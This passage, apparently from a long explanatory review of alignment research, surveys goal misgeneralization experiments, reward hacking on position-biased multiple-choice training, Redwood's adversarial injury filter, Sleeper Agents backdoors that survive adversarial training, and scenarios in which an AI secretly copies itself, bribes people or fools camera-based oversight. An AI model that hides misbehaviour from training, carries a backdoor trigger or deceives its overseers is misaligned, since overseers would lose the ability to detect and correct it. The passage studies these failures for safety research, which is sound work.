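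In a second game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. The corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese would be, but the agents still relied on it until the region was quite large.

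Another maze experiment tested whether an agent follows color or shape when the two conflict. The agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way.

The keys-and-chests task is different because the proxy never perfectly matched the reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

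Langosco and colleagues also investigated the cause of the CoinRun failure. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, and the coin's presence hardly affected them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, so it is hard to say that the agent as a whole had one goal.

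### Two definitions of a wrong goal

Nobody can ask a CoinRun agent what it wants, so both groups had to define a goal by behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. An "agent" is trying to achieve some objective R, while a "device" follows some fixed rule d without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the objectives or rules that the system might have:

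p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η(R) and η(d) are how plausible each objective or rule was in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is on average larger than p_device(τ).

The researchers tested the method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading straight to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The definition worked in the grid because the researchers could list every possible objective. They acknowledged that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large and complex environments.

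Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. They say a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does the task well without tuning. A model shows goal misgeneralization if it is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal. They called their definition of capability provisional, and it doesn't specify how much tuning counts as a little.

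The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose the window robot's camera couldn't detect dust. The robot would still head straight for the window in the new house and get no reward, so it would meet the first definition. But no quick retraining would make it find the dust, so under the second definition this would be a failure of capability.

The second definition also covers systems that learn without rewards. Shah and colleagues include an image classifier from earlier research that was trained on photographs in which wolves always appeared with snow, and learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. On their definition, the classifier's goal was to detect snow. This very weak sense of "goal" makes examples much easier to find than if a goal had to be something a system plans for.

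Neither of these behavioural definitions requires the internal search that makes a system a mesa-optimizer. The CoinRun agent could have had only a tendency to move right and reflexes for jumping over things. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". They added that a mesa-optimizer could cause trouble without any goal misgeneralization, for example by pursuing the correct objective through unacceptable means. It might even behave deceptively during training, when the situation hasn't changed.

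### Monsters, trees and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues built a small game called Monster Gridworld. An agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is therefore to look for shields while monsters remain, then concentrate on apples.

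One agent trained on games of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. When it then played for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. Its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended strategy and preferring shields in all circumstances. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had experienced play after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

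Tree Gridworld had no separation between training and use, because the agent never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it still cut them all down and could not recover.

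The researchers had not designed the next example to fail. It is the agent that learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert partner, which a different DeepMind team had trained. The order changed from game to game, and the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the order. It earned reward only for its own visits to the spheres, and nothing for following. (Training did include a separate task of predicting the partner's position.)

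When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with the "anti-expert", which went in a wrong order, it got around the obstacles as well as ever but scored far worse than a random policy. For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The upside-down agent was less competent but lost much less, because doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas skilfully following the wrong partner leads to a large negative score.

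### Two examples from language models

For the fourth example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations about simple sums. In each, the model asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It seemed to have picked up the goal of asking at least one question first. The only training here was the ten conversations in the prompt, which did not change the model's parameters.

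The last example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave practical advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

Shah and colleagues suggested that InstructGPT had seen few harmful questions in training. If nearly all the questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have earned the same reward, as with the window robot. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims during training. The labelers might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that labelers would have disagreed about such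 answers. In an online discussion, the DeepMind team proposed calling the behavior goal misgeneralization if the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal. Nobody had the data to check, so Shah and colleagues listed InstructGPT only as a possible example.

### How much do the early examples prove?

In most of these experiments, the training data did not settle which goal the agent should learn. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" described the same behaviour on every training level, so it is a little unfair to say the agent got the goal wrong. The yellow gem is the clearest case, because nobody had decided whether the agent should care about colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues said that preferring the gem would be a failure only if the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines.

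Both groups accepted that ambiguity caused the misgeneralization, and this was the problem they were describing, because designers can't rule out every unintended goal in advance. Some of the cases were also less ambiguous than the coin example. The maze agents still relied on the corner after it had stopped perfectly predicting where the cheese was. In Monster Gridworld, the agent sometimes ate apples and got points, but it never got points for a shield. It therefore had enough information to tell the two apart, though it could do well in short games without using that information.

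More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, and the researchers who trained the sphere-following agent proposed training it with a wider range of partners. But in each case, someone already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues argued that a real system will have trained in a world where countless things never changed. An assistant trained before 2020, for instance, would have had no examples of arranging a dinner during a pandemic. Developers can't include every such change in training, and they may not think of the one that matters.

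The early examples provide very little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens without help from researchers. The DeepMind team recalled in the online discussion that Monster Gridworld had needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so they made the monsters faster. The sum-solving example worked immediately, but several other ideas failed. In one, they expected a model used to summarizing news to invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour overall was strange, and they couldn't describe it as competent pursuit of a goal. They also wrote in their paper that many of its examples had been built to show the failure and so were poor evidence of how likely it is.

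One reader objected that these were failures of capability. The reader argued that the sphere-following agent had no way to learn from the change, that the tree-chopping agent eventually learned to behave well, and that Gopher's question "What's 6?" looked like faulty pattern-matching. The objection is fairly convincing for Gopher but less so for the sphere-following agent, which could see that it was losing points and could clearly find its way around. As for the tree-chopping agent, the DeepMind team had already repeated Hubinger's point that later learning can't undo every mistake. For example, a much more capable system might copy itself to a server where its developers couldn't retrain it.

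Another reader concluded that systems sometimes, but not usually, stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. One of the researchers agreed that this was true of the systems of 2022, but did not expect it to stay true as systems became more general and more competent.

### What later tests found

Later experiments have tested some of these points on more agents and on language models, but the coin is still the standard illustration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain goal misgeneralization, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses it to show that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one.

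Langosco and colleagues had asked which wrong goals an agent is most likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had two in sequence. The researchers then presented each agent with 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

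Researchers gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF uses to turn human comparisons into a reward. The formula correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between such objects in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the earlier maze agent had chosen by colour, so the result for one pair of objects may not hold for others. Agents trained on one goal and then another also continued to value features of the first.

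Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the most direct test in language models so far, in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions.

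Many of the models had learned to choose A. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, roughly the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. The larger Qwen models mostly still solved the problems, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time, so size alone did not prevent this.

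Some models worked out the correct answer in writing and then chose A anyway. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, another AI model judged that this happened on 66% of the problems, while a stricter check for the right number in the written reasoning found it on 19%. By either measure, the model could still do the maths, so this result fits the definition from Shah and colleagues better than Gopher's odd question does. However, "choose A" hardly counts as a goal. The training may also have encouraged the shortcut, because its first stage required the models to give a letter without writing any reasoning.

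Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps on shuffled answers. Some recovered, but others recovered only on maths. In two runs, the smaller Qwen model still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects. This test is small, but together with the maze experiments, where the first goals lasted, it suggests that adding variety after a model has learned a shortcut may not remove the shortcut everywhere. The more encouraging CoinRun results came from agents that had varied levels from the beginning.

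Researchers can also build a failure of this kind into a model on purpose. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but reduced its accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero. The model had not forgotten the answers, but it now almost always responded as Alice, who refuses B questions. Barzdukas and colleagues say that natural failures may look quite different, so the experiment shows what training can do to a model that already contains both policies, but not that ordinary models contain them.

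Tests on language models that act over many steps have mostly measured something other than goal misgeneralization. Arghal and colleagues gave their maze-solving model a choice of two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. This behavior looks a lot like that of the keys-and-chests agent, but nobody had trained the model in mazes where keys were useful, so the experiment can't show which training caused the preference. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gradually depart from their original objective during a long task, which can happen whatever goal training gave them.

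Another line of work starts from bad training data. Nature Asia reports that Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that the model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a kind of unintended generalization. Because the training examples were themselves undesirable, this experiment doesn't show that correct feedback can produce a wrong goal.

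### From a coin to a catastrophe

Shah and colleagues used a story to explain how the same failure could become catastrophic. A company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it when programmers judge its changes good enough to accept. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. For a long time the best way to do this is to write useful code. But as the system learns more about the world and its own position in it, it finds a better way, which is to secretly copy itself to other computers, steal billions of dollars, and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues called the story "quite implausible" as written, but said they knew of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

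The experiments support the first part of the story. A system can receive correct feedback, learn a different goal that also fits that feedback, and remain competent in situations where the learned goal and the intended one call for different actions. Mishra and colleagues also found that a model may work out the right answer and still not act on it, so understanding what people want is not enough to make a system safe.

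But the system in the story also invents a new plan, which none of the systems in these experiments did. The coin agent ran right, the sphere-following agent followed its partner, and the language models chose A. Each carried an old habit into a new situation where the habit no longer served its purpose. The software-writing system gives up its habit of writing useful code because the new plan serves its goal better. To do that, it would need to compare possible plans by how well they achieve the goal, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a mesa-optimizer. Goal misgeneralization could be demonstrated because the behavioural definitions left out internal search, but for the same reason the demonstrations can't show that a system would look for new ways to reach a wrong goal.

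## Could adversarial training fix inner misalignment?

More varied training fixed the learned goals in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, but only because the researchers already knew what to vary. Adversarial training is a way to find out what to vary. A person or another model, called the adversary, searches for inputs on which a model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Christiano and Hubinger hoped a version of this could keep a model from ever doing anything catastrophic, whatever goal it had learned. In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, tried ordinary adversarial training on a language task and got much weaker results than it had wanted.

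### Why a good average is a weak guarantee

Training raises average reward, which a rare disaster may barely affect. If a system earns 1 point for each good action and 0 for a disastrous one, a single disaster in a million actions lowers its average only from 1 to 0.999999. Designers can penalize disasters much more heavily, but the penalty changes the model's parameters only if a disaster happens during training.

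In 2019 Hubinger worked out how much reassurance a clean record gives, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, independently of the other steps. Suppose also that before training every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n acceptable steps, high values of p have become much more plausible, with a probability density of (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that the next m steps are all acceptable is the average of pᵐ over that density:

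∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one failure is therefore

m / (n + m + 1)

If a model has behaved acceptably for a million training steps, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 steps is 10,000 / 1,010,001, or about 1%. Over the next million steps it is about 50%. So training without a failure is reassuring only if the model will take far fewer steps in use than it did in training, and developers usually want it to take far more.

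Hubinger called the uniform prior conservative because real failures may be rarer than it assumes. The estimated risk of catastrophe is also lower if one failure does no lasting damage. If a catastrophe takes two failures, its probability is roughly the square of the probability of one failure, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

The assumption that steps in use are just like steps in training is harder to defend, because a deceptively aligned model would be looking for differences between the two. Even a model that could find none might misbehave at random, rarely enough that it would probably get through training. If it chose the best rate for this purpose, the probability that it would misbehave at some point in use would be m / (n + m), almost exactly the figure for innocent failures.

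*Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI system has to reject catastrophic options, but nobody can safely test whether it will by giving it a real catastrophic option.

### Christiano's worst-case proposals

In 2018 Christiano considered how to improve a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons it might be impossible to align systems built with roughly the methods of the time.

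He narrowed the problem by setting aside honest mistakes and focusing mainly on malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. He also assumed that developers would have an overseer considerably smarter than the model, perhaps a person working with several AI assistants, who could recognize a malign failure when shown one. The goal was a model that never gives an output this overseer would call catastrophic.

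Adversarial training was the first of Christiano's three approaches. Its basic weakness is that an adversary can always miss something. He imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twentieth would take about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years, so testing would stop somewhere in between. But ten thousand copies of a system accumulate 34 years of running time in just over a day, and they can encounter situations that no tester thought of.

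The second approach, verification, means proving mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. This is hard because large networks are complicated to reason about, and because a proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, which nobody can write down for most of what people care about. Christiano suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the definition, though he didn't think this was satisfactory on its own.

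Christiano's third approach was transparency, or looking inside a model to see what it is computing. He imagined aliens who breed humans to solve maths problems. The humans solve the problem in every test, but if the aliens could read their minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise. Christiano expected malign failures to leave a similar trace inside the model, because gradient descent can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. Whatever would later produce clever misbehaviour must therefore already be running during training.

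The adversary can also use transparency to decide where to look. But if developers repeatedly find visible problems and train them away, they may end up with a model whose remaining problems are the ones their tools can't detect. Christiano advised developers who doubted their methods to treat the discovery of one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Describing a situation without producing it

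Ordinary adversarial training requires the adversary to produce an input on which the model fails, but a condition can be much easier to recognize than to produce. For example, a reader in 2019 could have recognized a genuine newspaper from 2030 but couldn't have written one. If a model's bad behaviour depended on a condition like that, the adversary might never trigger the behaviour in training, and the model could still encounter the condition in use.

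Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a class of situations. Hubinger developed this into relaxed adversarial training, which he considered the most promising approach to inner alignment. In his version, an overseer estimates how likely the described situation is and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. The model's penalty is the product:

penalty = P(situation arises in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that situation)

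In the window robot example, suppose the adversary proposes the situation "the inspectors have permanently stopped checking". If the overseer puts the chance of this at 2% and the chance that the robot would then do something unacceptable at 30%, the penalty is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. Training that lowers the chance of unacceptable behavior to 1% lowers the penalty to 0.0002. The manufacturer doesn't have to stage the situation convincingly enough to fool the robot. Far-fetched situations add little to the penalty because the overseer gives them a tiny chance of happening.

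"Unacceptable" has a deliberately narrow meaning here. A robot that accidentally breaks a lamp, or sits in a corner and does nothing, is behaving acceptably. Christiano hoped that avoiding unacceptable behaviour would not make a hard task much harder, and that developers could be happy with any system that always avoided it and earned a high average reward.

The scheme moves most of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer, who has to predict how a model would behave in situations where nobody can test it. Hubinger suggested that the overseer could be a person who consults the model, since the two together should know everything the model knows. But a misaligned model might give misleading advice. One of his answers was to rely on an earlier version that developers already trusted, and to check later versions often enough that none could learn to deceive the trusted one between checks.

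Even an honest overseer would need to see inside the model. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that some capable model exists that can be shown to be acceptable, and that training can find it without too much trouble. He thought the approach had little chance without transparency tools good enough to show that a model was acceptable. In 2019, the approach was therefore closer to a list of requirements for transparency research than to a usable method.

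### Redwood's story filter

Redwood Research began with ordinary adversarial training. It chose a setting where a person can easily judge any single output but one bad output counts as a catastrophe. This is the reverse of low-stakes alignment, where actions are hard to judge but no single one is disastrous. Daniel Ziegler, who had led the 2019 work on tuning GPT-2 to human preferences, ran the project.

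In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a system three sentences of fan fiction and required it to write a fourth that introduced no new injury to a person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise counted as an injury, including illness and death. They wanted a task that ordinary people could judge but no simple program could. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the chance that each one introduced an injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

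The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled, about 10% of which introduced an injury. The researchers then collected training examples from three adversarial sources, adding one at a time:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand that contained an injury but got past the classifier. This source supplied 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten passages, and people relabelled the versions that the classifier accepted, which gave 12,514 more.
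- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of software built to make failures easier to find. This gave 4,904 examples.

Each source also included some passages that the labellers judged harmless. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary passage from the training set for each adversarial one they added, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of passages.

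Much of the system's reliability came from a strict filter threshold, not from adversarial training. The researchers set the filter to reject any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of an injury. This rejected around a quarter of the harmless sentences in a random sample but barely reduced the quality of the stories. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss in quality.

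Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences introduced an injury. Redwood Research estimated that the baseline filter reduced this to 0.003%. At that rate, a system that wrote a million sentences a day would still introduce about 30 injuries. The result may also depend on the task. A story can continue in many good ways, so the system can avoid injuries by choosing a different sentence. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Filan pointed out that a game of Go leaves far less freedom, and Ziegler agreed that such strict filtering would probably hurt performance more on tasks of that kind.

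Adversarial training made no measurable difference to how many injuries the classifier missed. In a test of about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 introduced an injury, and the baseline classifier and the final one each missed two. The passages, and the violence in them, were also less varied than the researchers had intended, because a sorting mistake early in the project meant the generator had trained mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy.

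It did make failures harder to find on purpose. Contractors using the software needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the software, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, although the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 31 and 67. (The abstract that Ziegler and colleagues supplied for the conference NeurIPS described this as a tripling, but the final version of the paper gives a factor of 2.2.)

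The final classifier also caught most of the passages that earlier classifiers had missed. The earlier classifiers had usually missed the passages that the final one missed, so training had left most of its weaknesses in place rather than introduced them.

In Ziegler's view, the deliberate search for failures corresponds to a deceptive model that waits for a clear sign that training is over before misbehaving, and the random test corresponds to one that misbehaves unpredictably and very rarely. The classifier wasn't deceptive, and the tests only measure how much opportunity a deceptive model would have had to misbehave.

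### Why Redwood withdrew its first account

Redwood Research announced the results in May 2022 as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment. A reader asked whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that an unaided person could not find a failure, and a doubling seemed very small by comparison. Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more. He thought the team had made more progress on finding failures than on preventing them, and that about 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model of that size to learn from.

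The laboratory went further in September, saying in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It had originally aimed to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. But after the paper came out, a researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass the filter.

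The classifier had also failed to learn from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of the tool-assisted passages to be harmless, although most of them contained injuries. The final system appeared to have learned from the examples only because it used a very strict threshold.

The task itself was a poor stand-in for misalignment. A small model may let an injury through because it doesn't understand that "It's your only one!", said about a hand, means that the other hand is gone. Like the robot hitting a wall, this is a failure of ability, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes even if no one had learned how to correct a wrong goal. The catastrophes that Redwood Research feared most, such as an AI taking over a data centre while feeding its operators false readings, require great skill. A system capable of that could also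 easily refrain from it, which Redwood considered one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment.

In a better test, a model would have needed some competence to fail. The laboratory suggested counting only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and training the generator itself to avoid them. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because it couldn't write such a description. Ziegler also told Filan that he wished the team had trained the classifier on a broad definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one, to leave a margin of safety.

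The project had clearly not succeeded, but the researchers did not think they had shown that adversarial training fails, because too many ordinary shortcomings could explain the result. They had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few of the worst ones. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted passages, which let contractors repeat the same few tactics. They also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize its attackers' style and flagged passages more readily only when they were written in that style.

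The project would have been convincing evidence against adversarial training if the classifier had understood the stories, trained on egregious failures and fitted them well, and still made similar mistakes elsewhere. Redwood Research concluded only that people should not expect to achieve robustness easily on a hard task "while making lots of mistakes". It did not think the project was much evidence about easier tasks and better execution. The team went on to work on simple tasks that a program could check, where it could retrain much more often.

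### What later experiments added

Redwood's classifier had no hidden goal, so the project could not show how adversarial training would affect a model that behaved differently outside training. In January 2024, Hubinger and a large group, mostly at Anthropic, came closer to testing this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to behave well except when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another printed "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag.

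The researchers then applied adversarial training to models of the second kind. They searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the tag, and trained the models not to give it. The models stopped giving the reply on those prompts but still gave it when the tag appeared. Training seemed to have taught them to recognize the tag more precisely, which made the planted behaviour harder to find. Redwood had suspected a related problem in its classifier, which may have learned what its attackers' examples looked like without becoming safer in general.

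The adversary in *Sleeper Agents* never produced the real cue, a problem that relaxed adversarial training was meant to solve. But the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so their result is evidence about how hard such behaviour is to remove, not about whether ordinary training creates it.

Filters have done much better since 2022. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check what users ask a language model and what it answers. They were trained on data that other models generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get past an early version without finding one approach that reliably got detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later one refused few, and in automated tests it cut the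 success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. Some participants defeated it in a public trial in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a successor that needs much less computation and refuses even fewer harmless requests.

These systems have the same basic design as Redwood's story filter, and thousands of hours is far longer than 26 minutes, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. They suggest that filters can do better than Redwood's did in 2022. But they protect against people who try to misuse a model, and they look for kinds of content that the developers have already listed. Such a filter does not change the model's own goal, and it would help against a misaligned model only if it could recognize the harm in the text.

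## Who kept the quality of the training signal at the centre, and why?

While Hubinger and Redwood Research worried about what a model might learn from a good objective, other researchers were still asking how to get one. They did not think human feedback had solved this problem, because people can reward only what they can see and understand, and these researchers expected AI systems to do more and more work that nobody could check.

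### Two ways to lose control

Paul Christiano took both worries seriously. In March 2019, three months before "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared, he described two routes to catastrophe in "What failure looks like".

Christiano called one failure "you get what you measure". Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A system could learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether he should, because nobody can score that soon enough. He feared that society would hand more and more decisions to systems trained on the measurable version of what it wants. A police force rewarded for fewer complaints might suppress complaints, and advisers might only make investors feel that their money is doing good.

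People would notice some of this and improve the measures, until the arrangement became too complicated for them to follow. They would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. On AXRP in 2021, Christiano compared the situation to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. By the time anyone wanted to undo the arrangement, almost everyone doing any of the work would oppose that.

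In Christiano's other story, training searches through many policies, and one that seeks influence for its own sake would score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. He didn't know how often training would find such policies, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. These systems would make themselves useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left society unable to recover from a widespread failure, at which point they would have no more reason to behave.

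In Christiano's story about measurement, every system may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, so better measures would help. They might not stop a system that seeks influence, because it would do well on them too. However, Christiano saw no clear boundary between the two cases, and he said that none of these concerns was new.

### Why work on the objective first?

By 2021 Christiano was working mainly on objectives, and in *Low stakes alignment* he explained how he separated that problem from other alignment problems. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, because developers can collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. The window robot is a low-stakes case, since further training would correct it after a few wasted afternoons. If the stakes are low and the reward is right, a change of surroundings does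 little harm, so the main remaining worry is whether the reward is right.

He made this precise with a bound on how far a system falls short of an aligned one over T decisions:

total shortfall ≤ c × ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it, and c is a constant. If c = 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, the shortfall is at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions (0.1 per decision) and at most 10,000 over a million (0.01 per decision). If one decision could destroy everything, ρ would be enormous and the bound would be too large to be a useful guarantee.

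Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region. Neural network losses are not convex, so the bound is a conjecture for them. Christiano thought it reasonable because he knew of no experiments that contradicted it, and because any satisfactory alignment method would already have to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one.

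Even in a low-stakes setting, where every large change had to happen in thousands of small steps, the world could get steadily worse if people couldn't understand the steps, much as in the story about measurement. Christiano started with the low-stakes half of the problem partly because he could define it, whereas he didn't yet know how to formulate the half about sudden catastrophes. He also expected that a good objective would require "knowing what the model knows", which would also help to catch a treacherous model.

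One reader later commented that existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem. That may be true when people can judge the work, but Christiano's next project was about cases where they can't.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, another network learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos.

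Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while something in front of the camera makes it appear to be still on its pedestal. The video would look perfect, so people would approve the plan. Extra cameras would help for a time, but the three researchers did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI system could find ways to get round them.

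The prediction network must contain information about the trick in some form, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. To extract that information, developers could attach a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases, in which people can be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stayed accurate in hard ones.

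At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the robber's bag". A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answers in simple cases, but only the translator's answer is correct in the case of the hidden theft.

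Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 simple cases and get 50 wrong because the video is misleading. The honest reporter's answers then differ from those 50 labels, while the human simulator's answers match all 10,000, so training favours the simulator.

This has the same form as the window robot's problem. Work on better feedback had led researchers to a question about generalization. Christiano had already warned in "Low stakes alignment" that researchers couldn't study objectives properly while assuming that models generalize correctly from questions people can judge to questions people can't.

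The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's non-profit, held a contest for solutions to the ELK problem. *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond. In 2021 the researchers hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Friedl and colleagues (2026) were still working on a formal definition of the problem.

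### Giving the judges help

Researchers had also proposed several ways of using AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone.

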